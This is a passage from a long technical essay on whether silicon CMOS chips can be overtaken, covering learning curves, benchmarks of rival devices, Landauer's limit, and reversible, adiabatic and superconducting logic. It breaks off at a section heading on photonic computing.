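High-k insulators are the strongest candidate for a small reset in the returns to research. Intel had been unable to thin the gate insulator for two generations, and the new material let it improve the gate's control of the channel again. Fins similarly let Intel lower the voltage, running transistors at 0.2 volts less than the flat ones of the previous generation. In both cases, research on an established part of the transistor had almost stopped producing gains, and a new material or shape made further work worthwhile.

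The pace of new chip generations did not recover after Intel introduced fin-shaped transistors in 2011. At the time, Intel planned its next two generations for 2013 and 2015, but the first arrived in 2014 and the second did not reach volume production until 2019.

The gains per generation have also shrunk. Each generation under Dennard's rules doubled density, while TSMC's N2 gives about a fifth of a doubling. Designers using N2 have to choose between 15% more speed and 30% less power instead of getting both. Each generation has also been harder to manufacture than the last. Chipmakers now need EUV machines that cost well over $100 million each, and they have to keep faulty connections below one in a trillion.

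The sub-paradigms look like a series of jumps, each of which offset only part of a decline before another was needed. They build on one another. Intel still used strain in its high-k transistors, and nanosheets still need high-k insulators. This makes each new step more useful than it would be alone, but engineers must also make every earlier improvement work again in a new structure.

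## Why the lead of silicon is hard to overcome

A rival to silicon has to compete with sixty years of accumulated investment as well as with the silicon transistor itself, so catching up is hard even though silicon's gains per generation have shrunk. Chipmakers have long experience of producing silicon chips cheaply, in factories and with tools they have already paid for. Engineers have trained on silicon and have software for designing with it, and users have programs written for existing chips.

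### Production experience and Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time total output doubled. The general form of this observation is Wright's law,

cost = C₁ · x^(−b)

where x is cumulative output, C₁ is the cost of the first unit and b sets the pace of learning. Each doubling of output multiplies cost by 2^(−b). If costs fall 20% per doubling, b is about 0.32.

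Suppose each doubling of output cuts cost by 20%, and silicon has been through 20 doublings, a million-fold increase in output. Its cost is then 0.8^20, or about 1/87, of what it was at the start. A rival that is ten times better in principle starts at a tenth of silicon's original cost, which is 8.7 times silicon's current cost. The tenfold advantage is equivalent to 10.3 doublings, because 0.8^10.3 is about a tenth. To match silicon's current cost, the rival must make up the other 9.7 doublings by increasing its own output about 800-fold.

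The gap is smaller if the rival can use some of silicon's methods, and larger if silicon keeps improving. The table assumes that the rival's output doubles every year.

| Silicon's doublings that the rival inherits | Rival's starting cost (silicon = 1) | Years to parity if silicon stands still | Years to parity if silicon's output doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 19 |
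| 5 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.93 | already cheaper | already cheaper |

A rival to silicon needs buyers while its chips are still more expensive. If the rival inherits nothing from silicon and silicon stops improving, the first buyers pay almost nine times the price of silicon. The average premium over the whole catch-up period is about 46%, because most of the chips are sold near the end, when the gap is small. Research on a new paradigm could therefore be very productive for a decade or more before it made computing any cheaper.

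A starting gap of 20 doublings is plausible. Etiemble notes that a carbon-nanotube processor of 2019 had 14,000 transistors, about half as many as Intel's 8086 of 1978. A silicon graphics processor of 2020 had 54 billion, 22 doublings more than the nanotube processor. This is only a rough indication of the gap, because it compares the complexity of single chips, not total output.

Wright's law describes falling costs better than it explains them. It usually forecasts much the same costs as Moore's law, so the data cannot show that production itself lowers costs. If research causes most of the decline, a well-funded rival could close part of its cost gap with silicon in the laboratory.

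### Factories, design tools and programs

A company that already owns a silicon factory can keep selling as long as the price covers materials, power and labour, while a newcomer's price must also cover the factory. If plant and equipment make up half the cost of a chip, the owner can halve the price for a while and still be better off staying in business. New factories have become so expensive that by 2021, according to Etiemble, only TSMC and Samsung could make the most advanced chips.

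*Roadmap on low-power electronics* (Ramesh, Salahuddin and colleagues, 2024) describes solar power as a case in which an established technology lost such an advantage. In 2010 solar electricity in the United States cost about 27 cents per kilowatt-hour and wholesale electricity about 5 cents. A government programme aimed to cut the cost of solar fivefold by 2020 and succeeded early, helped by mass production of panels in China. But nobody had to replace their appliances to use solar power, because panels deliver the same electricity as a coal plant, whereas a new kind of switch may need new design methods and new programs.

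A rival technology with a better switch than CMOS still lacks most of the other advantages that Verkest (2011) listed in *Benchmarking Beyond CMOS Devices*. A CMOS transistor cost less than a billionth of a dollar, and designers could connect transistors through more than ten layers of wiring. They also had design software and libraries of ready-made circuits, and could put logic, memory and analog circuits on one chip.

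Existing software does less to protect silicon's lead, because programs depend on a chip's instruction set and not on its material. A carbon nanotube processor could run programs written for silicon chips, just as IBM's transistor-based 7090 ran programs written for the vacuum-tube 709. Software is a serious obstacle only for rivals that compute in a different way, as many optical and analog designs do.

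### Lock-in or merit

In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur published a model in which an early lead can become permanent. Suppose half of all buyers prefer technology A by 10 points and half prefer B by 10 points. Each adoption makes a technology one point more valuable to later buyers, for instance because more programs are written for it. Buyers arrive in random order, and at first each chooses the technology they prefer. If A happens to get more than 10 adoptions ahead, even buyers who prefer B choose A from then on.

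The winner can be the worse technology in the long run. Suppose technology A starts at 10 points and gains one point with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 5 and gains two points with every ten. Every buyer sensibly chooses A. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20 points, but B would have been worth 25 after the same number.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that markets should rarely settle on an inferior technology, because anyone who recognises the better one can profit by backing it. Silicon's history mostly supports them. Silicon overtook germanium, which came first in transistors, and MOS circuits later overtook bipolar ones despite a long head start for bipolar. Josephson computers had backers, and physical limits were a major reason they failed.

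Even if silicon won on merit, its lead may now be larger than its merit justifies. Testing this would require comparing silicon with its rivals as if engineers could manufacture all of them equally well.

### Benchmarks of possible successors

Two Intel researchers, Nikonov and Young (2013), made roughly this comparison in *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking*. They assumed that every device would work as its inventors intended, however hard it might be to make. They compared 13 rival devices with CMOS at a feature size of 15 nanometres, using the industry roadmap's forecast for silicon transistors in 2018. For each device they calculated the area, delay and energy of three circuits: an inverter driving four others, a two-input logic gate and a 32-bit adder.

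Several rivals were tunnelling transistors, which can work at a lower voltage because electrons tunnel through an energy barrier instead of climbing over it. Many others were spintronic devices, which store or carry information in the direction of magnetisation. The table gives results for the adder. Its last column assumes that cooling can remove only 10 watts per square centimetre, so circuits that would produce more heat than this have to run more slowly.

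| Device | Delay (picoseconds) | Energy (femtojoules) | Energy × delay (fast CMOS = 1) | Additions per second per area, with limited cooling (fast CMOS = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast CMOS | 84 | 2.48 | 1 | 1 |
| Tunnelling, two semiconductors | 138 | 0.59 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Tunnelling, graphene ribbon | 331 | 0.23 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Tunnelling, one semiconductor | 1,378 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Graphene junction | 110 | 15.49 | 8 | 0.2 |
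| Spin wave | 12,084 | 0.26 | 15 | 1.0 |
| All-spin logic | 26,261 | 20.78 | 2,600 | 0.1 |

Six of the 13 rivals used less energy than fast CMOS, but none was faster. Only the first two tunnelling designs clearly beat it on energy multiplied by delay, by a factor of about 2.6. When cooling was limited, only one rival completed more additions than fast CMOS, even though fast CMOS had to run at about a fifth of its full speed. Nikonov and Young thought it presumptuous to expect accuracy better than a factor of two, so even these leads are small.

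A second round of comparisons, *Benchmarking of Beyond-CMOS Exploratory Devices for Logic Integrated Circuits* (Nikonov and Young, 2015), added memory, standby power and complete arithmetic units. Tunnelling transistors were still the leading low-power option.

*Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications* (Pan and Naeemi, 2017) is the latest full benchmarking round that covers ordinary logic. More realistic models made the graphene junction and some magnetic devices look worse, while better materials and simulations improved several tunnelling designs. Pan and Naeemi dropped seven devices that were uncompetitive or that few people still worked on, including the graphene-ribbon transistor, one of the two designs clearly ahead in 2013.

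When additions were divided into very short stages, so that a new one could start before the last had finished, most of the electronic rivals and three magnetic ones completed more additions than fast CMOS under the same limit on heat. Slow devices that produce little heat gain most from this arrangement because they can do more work before reaching the limit.

The 2023 edition of the industry roadmap still reproduced these results and concluded that nobody had yet identified a device competitive with the CMOS transistor (IRDS, 2023). The results are evidence that silicon leads on merit as well as experience, because the comparison assumed manufacturing capabilities that its rivals did not have. The test was still not neutral, since engineers have spent decades designing adders and similar circuits around the strengths of CMOS. Nikonov and Young point out that magnetic devices keep their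 state without power, which is not an advantage in an adder.

### New materials in the same transistor

Rivals that keep the MOS transistor and replace only its silicon channel look better in simulations. Afzalian (2025), in *Ab-initio-NEGF Fundamental Roadmap for Carbon-Nanotube and Two-Dimensional-Material MOSFETs*, compared silicon with carbon nanotubes and with sheets a single layer thick. Nanotubes carried the most current at gate lengths down to 9 nanometres, and did so at a lower voltage than silicon. Hafnium disulphide performed best at shorter gate lengths and worked down to 5 nanometres. The silicon sheet, which was 4.4 nanometres thick, worked only down to about 11 nanometres. But Intel had already shown a silicon transistor with a 6-nanometre gate, so 11 nanometres is not a limit on silicon in general.

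The simulated nanotube transistors also assume 250 well-placed nanotubes per micrometre. *Compact Modeling of Oxide-Semiconductor, 2D Material, Carbon Nanotube, and Cryogenic Transistors* (2026) started from models fitted to measured devices and calculated a delay of 0.15 picoseconds for nanotubes. Molybdenum disulphide, the best-studied of the sheet materials, had a delay of 1.7 picoseconds, which missed the roadmap's target. Both figures are best cases, because they leave out unwanted resistance and capacitance around the transistor.

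Working circuits do not yet match the simulations. According to *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), inverters made from sheet materials still switch more slowly than advanced silicon and usually use more power. Tom's Hardware reports that imec's 2026 roadmap has new silicon generations arriving about every three years, so a material that needs ten years of development must compete with silicon three generations ahead of today's.

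### The hardware lottery

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the basic methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them slowly, and many people concluded that the approach did not work. Neural networks began to succeed widely around 2012, after researchers moved them to graphics processors developed for video games.

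The hardware lottery makes silicon's lead harder to measure, because researchers drop methods that run badly on existing chips, and the programs that remain make those chips look like the right ones. Rival hardware suited to an abandoned method then has no customers. The theory is hard to test because nobody knows how well the abandoned ideas would have done on other hardware. Neural networks show that good ideas can lose out for decades and still recover once suitable hardware appears.

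Pan and Naeemi's results show how much the choice of task matters. They tested devices on a cellular neural network, a grid of simple units that had to recall a stored pattern from an input with 10% noise. Magnetic devices did far better on this task than on the adder, because a single magnet can add up its inputs as a neuron does, while an electronic version needs an amplifier for each neuron and connection. In *Beyond-CMOS Non-Boolean Logic Benchmarking*, they predicted up to a threefold improvement in energy multiplied by delay.

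### How rivals have broken such leads

New switches have usually started in markets where the old one was weak, as transistors did in hearing aids and integrated circuits in missiles. Buyers in these markets pay for the early doublings of production that lower the new switch's cost. The games market similarly funded the development of graphics processors before scientists adopted them in the early 2000s. Etiemble reports that by November 2021, seven of the ten fastest supercomputers used them.

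Other newcomers succeeded because existing factories could make them. MOS transistors used the same silicon, oxide and photolithography as bipolar ones, and by 1964, according to Etiemble, MOS chips were denser and cheaper to make. As the table on Wright's law implies, MOS did not need a tenfold advantage because it could build on many earlier doublings of cumulative production. Gallium arsenide could build on far fewer. Nikonov and Young accordingly list the ability to share a wafer with CMOS among the requirements for a successor.

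### Whether AI is such a market

Neural networks spend most of their computing time on matrix multiplication. Each output of a layer is a sum of inputs, each multiplied by a stored number called a weight, and a large model repeats this billions of times. A rival to silicon that was good only at matrix multiplication could serve an enormous market. It would also need far less new software than a general-purpose computer would, because most AI programs use the same few routines for the multiplication.

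Prytkova and Vannuccini (2020), in *On the Basis of Brain*, describe AI as a shock to the established chip design, which carries out instructions one after another. They consider whether chipmakers will combine conventional and AI processors in a new standard chip that serves most customers, or whether the industry will split into separate markets with their own chips. A rival to silicon would benefit more from a split, because it would have to beat silicon at only one task. But Prytkova and Vannuccini also stress flexibility, which specialised AI processors lack. A device built around today's neural networks could lose its market if researchers changed their methods.

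Silicon also does matrix multiplication very well. IRDS estimates that an accelerator made with another technology would have to perform about ten times better than a CMOS one to be worth adopting. Pan and Naeemi's threefold gain falls short of that, even though it comes from a circuit that favours magnetic devices. The price-performance of AI chips has recently improved by about 40% a year, so even a tenfold lead would last only about seven years.

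Chips that multiply inside their memory, to avoid moving weights back and forth, can be compared more directly. Three researchers at TSMC, writing in the roadmap by Ramesh and colleagues, compared designs that engineers had built and tested. Digital designs using SRAM had the best combination of speed per area and energy efficiency. Designs using newer kinds of memory were competitive in energy efficiency, and much of their disadvantage in density disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much data each chip could store.

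A technology competing with silicon would find rich customers and a narrow task in AI, but silicon already serves that market well enough. Nearly all the money spent on AI chips goes to silicon, which pays for new factories and adds to the production experience that a rival has to match.

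## The energy limit on computing and designs that could pass it, 1961 to 2026

Benchmarks of silicon's rivals compare them with today's CMOS. A limit that no improvement to CMOS could overcome would be a stronger reason to leave it. Ho and colleagues put that limit at about 200 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's H100. Thermodynamics allows far greater efficiency. It sets a minimum energy only for discarding information, so some designs could go below even that minimum by discarding hardly any.

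### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat for every bit it erases, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, derive the limit from a memory that holds one bit:

1. The memory is equally likely to hold 0 or 1. Its entropy, which measures how many states it could be in, is k ln 2.
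2. The computer resets the memory to 0, whatever it held before. Only one state is now possible, so the entropy is zero.
3. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy cannot fall on average. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2.
4. The surroundings gain this entropy by absorbing heat. At temperature T, that takes at least kT ln 2.

At room temperature (300 kelvin) the limit is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit. It does not depend on what the memory is made of. By Ho and colleagues' figures, a CMOS gate of about 2023 used at least 10^−16 joules each time it switched, roughly 35,000 times the limit.

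Ordinary logic also erases information. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so the inputs cannot be recovered from an output of 0.

### Experiments on single bits

Nobody tested the limit for about fifty years, because the heat from erasing one bit is too small to measure directly. Physicists instead learned to calculate this heat from the path of a particle and the forces on it.

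Bérut and colleagues used a glass bead two micrometres wide, suspended in water. A laser switching between two spots held the bead in one of two energy wells, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells, moved the water to push the bead towards one side, and raised the barrier again. The heat approached Landauer's limit as they erased more slowly. But the bead ended up in the wrong well in at least 5% of trials, and the minimum heat is lower for incomplete erasure. At 95% success, it is 0.49 kT, about 71% of the full limit.

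Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure with a smaller particle and a higher barrier. A computer tracked the particle and adjusted the electric force on it every 10 milliseconds. The average work fitted the formula

work ÷ kT = 0.71 + 1.39/τ

where τ is the length of the erasure in units of about 15 seconds. An erasure that took 15 seconds therefore cost about three times the limit. The formula gives 0.71 (±0.03) for infinitely slow erasure, against a predicted 0.693. As a control, the researchers lowered and raised the barrier in the same way without pushing the particle to one side. The work then fell to 0.05, which is strong evidence that the erasure itself costs energy.

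Magnetic memory bits gave a similar but less precise result. In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong, Lambson and colleagues, 2014), magnets less than 100 nanometres across lost 6.1 (±1.4) × 10^−21 joules per erasure in one set of runs and 4.2 (±0.9) × 10^−21 in another. These figures exclude the energy used by the electromagnets that did the erasing, and a full sweep of the magnetic field took 20 minutes.

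A DRAM cell, the standard element of main memory, stores a bit as charge on a capacitor behind a transistor. Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, counted the electrons in such a cell one by one and found that it could not reach Landauer's limit even with unlimited time. Unlike beads and magnets, which have two wells in which a bit can rest, a DRAM cell has only one, so a stored charge is always out of balance and releases heat as soon as the transistor lets it move.

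In their theory, greater reliability requires more heat. The heat is approximately (z²/2)kT, where z is the distance between the stored charge and the boundary between 0 and 1, in standard deviations of thermal noise. An error rate of 0.2% requires a z of 2.9, which means about six times the heat of Landauer's limit. One error in 10^15 requires a z of 7.9, or about 45 times the limit. Shimizu and colleagues expect the same constraint in most electronics, since nearly all of it consists of transistors and capacitors.

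### How far away the limit is

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses Landauer's limit to calculate a ceiling on the energy efficiency of AI chips. At that limit, one joule can erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. An arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and returns one, so it loses 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. This gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Present chips perform about 10^13, so they could improve three-million-fold, or by 6.5 orders of magnitude, before reaching it.

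Forethought calls this a rough research note, and its result depends heavily on the assumption of ten erasures. Ten is close to the logical minimum for the whole operation. A circuit could approach that minimum only by keeping almost every intermediate result, but ordinary circuits discard them. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers in the usual way takes 64 AND gates for the first stage alone. Ho and colleagues allowed between 30 and 3,000 switching events for a 4-bit operation at the limits of CMOS, which corresponds to 120 to 12,000 for an 8-bit one.

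The estimate also assumes that each erasure uses only the minimum possible energy. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, stresses that only infinitely slow erasure reaches this minimum. The table replaces Forethought's two assumptions with less favourable ones.

| Bits erased per operation | Energy per erasure (Landauer limit = 1) | Remaining gain over present chips |
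|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 million-fold |
| 120 | 1 | 250,000-fold |
| 10 | 45 (reliable transistor–capacitor memory) | 67,000-fold |
| 120 | 45 | 5,600-fold |

Wires and memory would reduce these gains further. Even the last figure is well above the CMOS ceiling of about 200-fold, but nobody has a device that would reach it at a useful speed.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erased anything could avoid it. Every step would have to be reversible, meaning its output determines its input. ACM Ubiquity's *Is Computing in Reverse the Next Big Thing?* points out that a reversible circuit therefore needs as many outputs as inputs. The Toffoli gate, a standard example, copies its first two inputs to its outputs and flips the third only if the first two are both 1.

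| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 |
| 010 | 010 |
| 011 | 011 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 101 | 101 |
| 110 | 111 |
| 111 | 110 |

A Toffoli gate gives a different output for each input, and a second Toffoli gate restores the original input. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two inputs. Engineers can build any logical function from Toffoli gates if they supply some extra bits with fixed values.

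Landauer gave up on the idea of a reversible machine because he thought it would fill its memory with records of past steps. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) recounts how Charles Bennett, a younger colleague at IBM, solved this problem in 1973. The machine computes the answer, copies it, and then runs the whole computation backwards, which returns its working memory to the starting state. This takes twice as long, and the machine still needs enough memory to hold the full record before it runs backwards.

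In 1989 Bennett showed how to trade memory against time. Suppose a computation has ten stretches. The machine saves a snapshot after each one, then runs the first nine stretches backwards to clear every snapshot except the last, so ten stretches take 19 runs. It can divide each stretch into ten in the same way. With six levels of division, a computation of a million steps needs room for only 55 snapshots, but takes 19^6 (about 47 million) steps, 47 times as many as an ordinary computation.

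### Adiabatic circuits

Reversible logic alone saves almost no energy in an ordinary chip, because the chip wastes far more energy charging its wires than Landauer's limit requires. When a gate connects a wire of capacitance C to a supply at voltage V, charge rushes through the transistor and half the energy drawn, ½CV², turns into heat there. The other half becomes heat when the wire discharges.

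An adiabatic circuit raises the supply voltage gradually, so that it is never far above the voltage on the wire. If the ramp lasts for time t and the transistor has resistance R, the current is CV/t. The heat is the current squared, times the resistance, times the duration:

heat = (CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

A ramp that lasts 20 times RC loses a tenth of ½CV², and one that lasts 200 times RC loses a hundredth. A given transistor must therefore run ten times slower to lose a tenth as much energy. When the supply ramps down again, the charge on the wire flows back into the supply for the next cycle. Because the supply ramps up and down every cycle, it also acts as the chip's clock, and engineers call it a power clock. The circuit must be reversible too, because a transistor that erases a bit usually connects two points at different voltages, and energy is lost as charge rushes between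 them.

An energy saving is hard to judge without knowing the circuit's speed. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for converting ordinary circuit designs into adiabatic ones, warns that slowing down any adiabatic circuit can make it look better.

### Vaire's chip and recent simulations

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built adiabatic prototype chips in the 1990s. Michael Frank, who worked on them as a student, told Quanta Magazine that reviewers of research proposals thought industry should pay for such work, while industry found it strange. Ordinary chips were improving so fast that the work seemed unnecessary.

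Frank now works at Vaire Computing, a London company that has built the most complete test so far. Its Ice River chip combines reversible logic with a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth, to supply the power clock. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in August 2025 the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same computation. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, an ordinary square-wave supply would have used 1.77 times as much energy to drive a bank of capacitors and 1.41 times as much to drive an adder. The adder figure matches the 30% saving. Data moved through the chip at 500 million cycles a second.

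Ice River shows that a chip with its own resonator can recover some of its energy, although by these figures it still lost 56 to 71% of the energy an ordinary supply would have used. Vaire's simulations had predicted a saving of 50%. The chip doesn't show that adiabatic chips beat good ordinary ones. Vaire used an old 22-nanometre process with flat transistors, and its co-founder Hannah Earley told Clarke in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that the company had kept the logic simple and unoptimised.

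Simulations of newer transistors show larger gains. Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic*, modelled gates in TSMC's 16-nanometre FinFET process. The best single gates used 3.8 times less energy than ordinary CMOS gates, and an adder used up to 5.3 times less. The power clock worked best with a nearly triangular wave instead of the usual flat-topped one. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) also reports energy savings of up to about five times, but only at reduced speed.

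Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025) says Vaire's road map includes a 4,000-fold improvement in energy efficiency, probably 10 or 15 years away. Vaire could not achieve this just by slowing the chip. Even if all of Ice River's losses fell in proportion to its speed, the adder would have to drop from 500 million cycles a second to about 180,000. Vaire would also need much better transistors and resonators. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* described Vaire as a small company with seed funding whose chips were still proofs of concept.

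### Superconducting logic

Superconducting circuits use less energy per switch because their signals are much smaller. IBM's Josephson gates, which it abandoned in 1983, represented a 1 with a steady voltage. Later researchers adopted single-flux-quantum logic, which represents a 1 with a brief pulse during a clock cycle and a 0 with no pulse. When the current through a Josephson junction exceeds its critical value, the junction lets one unit of magnetic flux through, produces a voltage pulse a few picoseconds long, and returns to rest by itself. This unit is fixed at 2.07 × 10^−15 webers and is the same one that limited IBM's memory.

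Each pulse uses an amount of energy roughly equal to the critical current multiplied by the magnetic flux quantum. At 100 microamps, the lowest critical current that IBM considered safe from thermal noise, this is 2 × 10^−19 joules.

Adiabatic superconducting logic uses even less energy. Its basic element, the quantum flux parametron, stores a bit as the direction of a current. A rising supply current gradually turns the element's single energy well into two, and a weak input current determines which one it settles into. The element never drops abruptly from a high energy to a low one, so running it more slowly wastes less energy, as in adiabatic CMOS. Researchers at Yokohama National University built a 4-bit processor from these elements, with more than 20,000 junctions, and described it in 2021. They reported an energy use of about 1.4 × 10^−21 joules per junction at five billion cycles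 a second. That is half of Landauer's limit at room temperature, but about 35 times the limit at 4.2 kelvin, where the circuit operates.

The energy needed for cooling offsets much of this advantage. Even an ideal refrigerator needs (300 − 4.2)/4.2, or about 70, joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to room temperature. Real refrigerators need several hundred to a thousand. Cooling also cannot avoid Landauer's limit. Erasing a bit at 4.2 kelvin releases 71 times less heat than at 300 kelvin, but that heat plus the work of an ideal refrigerator equals exactly kT ln 2 at room temperature.

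The smallest energies come from memory experiments. A superconducting vortex is a tiny whirlpool of current around one unit of magnetic flux. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) pushed a vortex back and forth between two resting places a few nanometres apart in a niobium film. They calculated the work from changes in the magnetic field. In some runs the work fell below Landauer's limit, but only when the vortex was jumping at random and so could not store a bit. Their apparatus could not perform a true erasure. In a simulation fitted to the measurements, erasure used about five times the limit at 150,000 cycles a second. They expect it to use about ten times the limit at 250 million cycles a second.

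The table compares these devices with a CMOS gate that uses 10^−16 joules.

| Device | Energy at 4.2 K (joules) | With an ideal refrigerator | With 1,000 joules of work per joule removed | Advantage over CMOS in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-flux-quantum junction | 2 × 10^−19 | 1.4 × 10^−17 | 2 × 10^−16 | none; twice the energy |
| Flux parametron, per junction | 1.4 × 10^−21 | 10^−19 | 1.4 × 10^−18 | about 70-fold |
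| Vortex bit, simulated erasure | 2 × 10^−22 | 1.4 × 10^−20 | 2 × 10^−19 | about 500-fold |

The comparison makes the superconducting devices look better than they are, because a gate needs several junctions and a vortex memory needs circuits to move and read the vortex. Amir (2026) similarly argues in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that the vortex bit's claimed million-fold advantage over present chips shrinks considerably once refrigeration is included.

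Size is a harder problem than cooling. Imec has proposed a process that would fit about 400 million junctions on a square centimetre, while the H100 averages about ten billion transistors in the same area. Memory also remains a weakness, as it was for IBM. Fridman and colleagues cite a vortex memory cell one micrometre square, a hundred times the area of an average H100 transistor. Supporters have nevertheless kept returning to the technology. De Liso and colleagues note that in 2014 a US intelligence research agency began a multi-year effort to build a superconducting computer.

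### Leakage, clocks and errors

Slowing an adiabatic circuit saves energy only up to a point, because transistors leak all the time. If a cycle lasts t, the charging loss is a/t for some constant a, and the leakage loss is P × t, where P is the leakage power. The total is lowest when the two are equal. Cutting leakage power tenfold reduces this minimum only by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. However, slow circuits can use transistors with a higher threshold voltage, which leak far less. These switch more slowly, but that matters less in a circuit that is already slow.

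The power clock can also lose the energy that the logic saves. If the logic loses 1% of the energy in each cycle and the clock generator loses 10%, the whole chip cuts energy use about ninefold, whereas the logic alone would cut it a hundredfold. *RENESIS* counts only the charge that the logic takes from the clock, so its savings are upper bounds. Ice River's result is stronger evidence because the chip includes its own resonator. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) proposes a better resonator, based on inductors that store energy in the motion of a superconductor's electrons. Its analysis suggests that the circuit could recycle 29/30 of its energy each cycle, although nobody has measured this on a working chip.

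Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* objects that perfect reversibility is impossible and that reversible computers make error correction harder. Correcting an error erases the record of what went wrong, which uses energy, but the minimum is small if errors are rare. With one error in ten billion operations, a computer has to erase only about 3.5 × 10^−9 bits per operation, so error correction alone would still allow it to use hundreds of millions of times less energy than a computer that erases one bit per operation. In practice the savings would be smaller, because the correcting circuits also need energy, and they take up space. Complexity is the more immediate obstacle. Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014), in *Adiabatic CMOS*, listed it as a burden, along with the lack of automated design tools, which *RENESIS* now aims to supply.

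### The cost of slow chips

Vaire's solution to slow chips is to use more of them. In an interview with FirstPrinciples, Earley said that running a chip at half speed cuts its power to a quarter. Two such chips do the same work as one full-speed chip using half the electricity. AI suits this arrangement because its computations can be divided easily among many processors.

Whether this saves money depends on the price of chips. The table shows the total cost of a fixed amount of work at Ho and colleagues' prices ($30,000 for an H100 and $3,000 for five years of its electricity), and with chips at a hundredth of that price. The table assumes that energy per operation falls exactly in proportion to speed.

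| Slowdown per chip | Chips needed | Total cost at $30,000 a chip | Total cost at $300 a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | $33,000 | $3,300 |
| 2-fold | 2 | $61,500 | $2,100 |
| 3-fold | 3 | $91,000 | $1,900 |
| 10-fold | 10 | $300,300 | $3,300 |

At present prices, slower chips would not be worth buying even if the electricity to run them were free. They would be worth buying only if chips became far cheaper relative to electricity, or where a data centre cannot get more power at any reasonable price.

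Supporters reply that cool chips can sit much closer together, which saves space, materials and the time spent moving data. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, agreed in Science News that dense packing could make up for the slower speed, but said it would raise the cost. A chip's selling price also includes a profit, so the manufacturer's own cost is lower than the table assumes, but this is unlikely to make up the whole hundredfold difference.

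### What each route would do to the ceiling and to returns

Adiabatic CMOS is a sub-paradigm because it keeps silicon transistors and changes how the circuit uses them. It could therefore draw on silicon's factories and production experience. Vaire also plans to hide the reversible logic behind an ordinary interface so that existing programs would run. In principle, adiabatic CMOS could pass Landauer's limit, but in practice leakage and the power clock set its ceiling. The measured savings of 1.4-fold and simulated savings of about fivefold are weak evidence of how high that ceiling is.

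Superconducting logic would be a new paradigm. Its single-flux-quantum form could be much faster, but with ordinary refrigerators it would not raise the energy ceiling. The adiabatic form could raise the ceiling by a factor of perhaps a few tens, after accounting for the energy used in cooling. For progress to continue beyond that, engineers would have to keep shrinking the circuits, which the fixed unit of flux makes harder than it was for silicon.

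Raising the efficiency ceiling would barely affect returns to research today. In the growth equation with a ceiling, research productivity is proportional to 1 − A/K, where A is current efficiency and K is the ceiling. If CMOS efficiency can still improve 207-fold, this factor is 0.995, so removing the ceiling would raise research productivity by only about 0.5%. After a further hundredfold improvement in CMOS, the factor would be 0.52, and removing the ceiling would nearly double research productivity. The equation covers only efficiency. The effect on price-performance would come even later, because free electricity would cut the five-year cost of an H100 by only about 9%.

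Vaire made a stronger claim about returns in an interview with Maddyness, saying that its chips provide a new scaling law with at least several decades of further growth, because engineers can keep recovering a larger share of the energy. A chip that recovers 90% wastes twice as much as one that recovers 95%, so small improvements in recovery could repeatedly double efficiency. But Dennard's rules made transistors faster and cheaper as well as more efficient, whereas slower ramps improve efficiency but reduce speed. To match silicon's past progress, researchers would have to reduce resistance, leakage and clock losses together without slowing the chip. One test chip cannot show how quickly those losses fall as research effort grows.

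## Photonic, analog and three-dimensional chips, 2015 to 2026

Adiabatic and superconducting circuits would perform ordinary logic with less energy. Photonic and analog in-memory chips are designed for AI's main operation, multiplying a matrix of weights by a vector (a list of inputs). Photonic processors do this with light, and analog in-memory chips do it with electric currents inside the memory that holds the weights. Three-dimensional chips leave the arithmetic unchanged but place memory closer to the circuits that perform it.

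### How light multiplies a matrix by a vector

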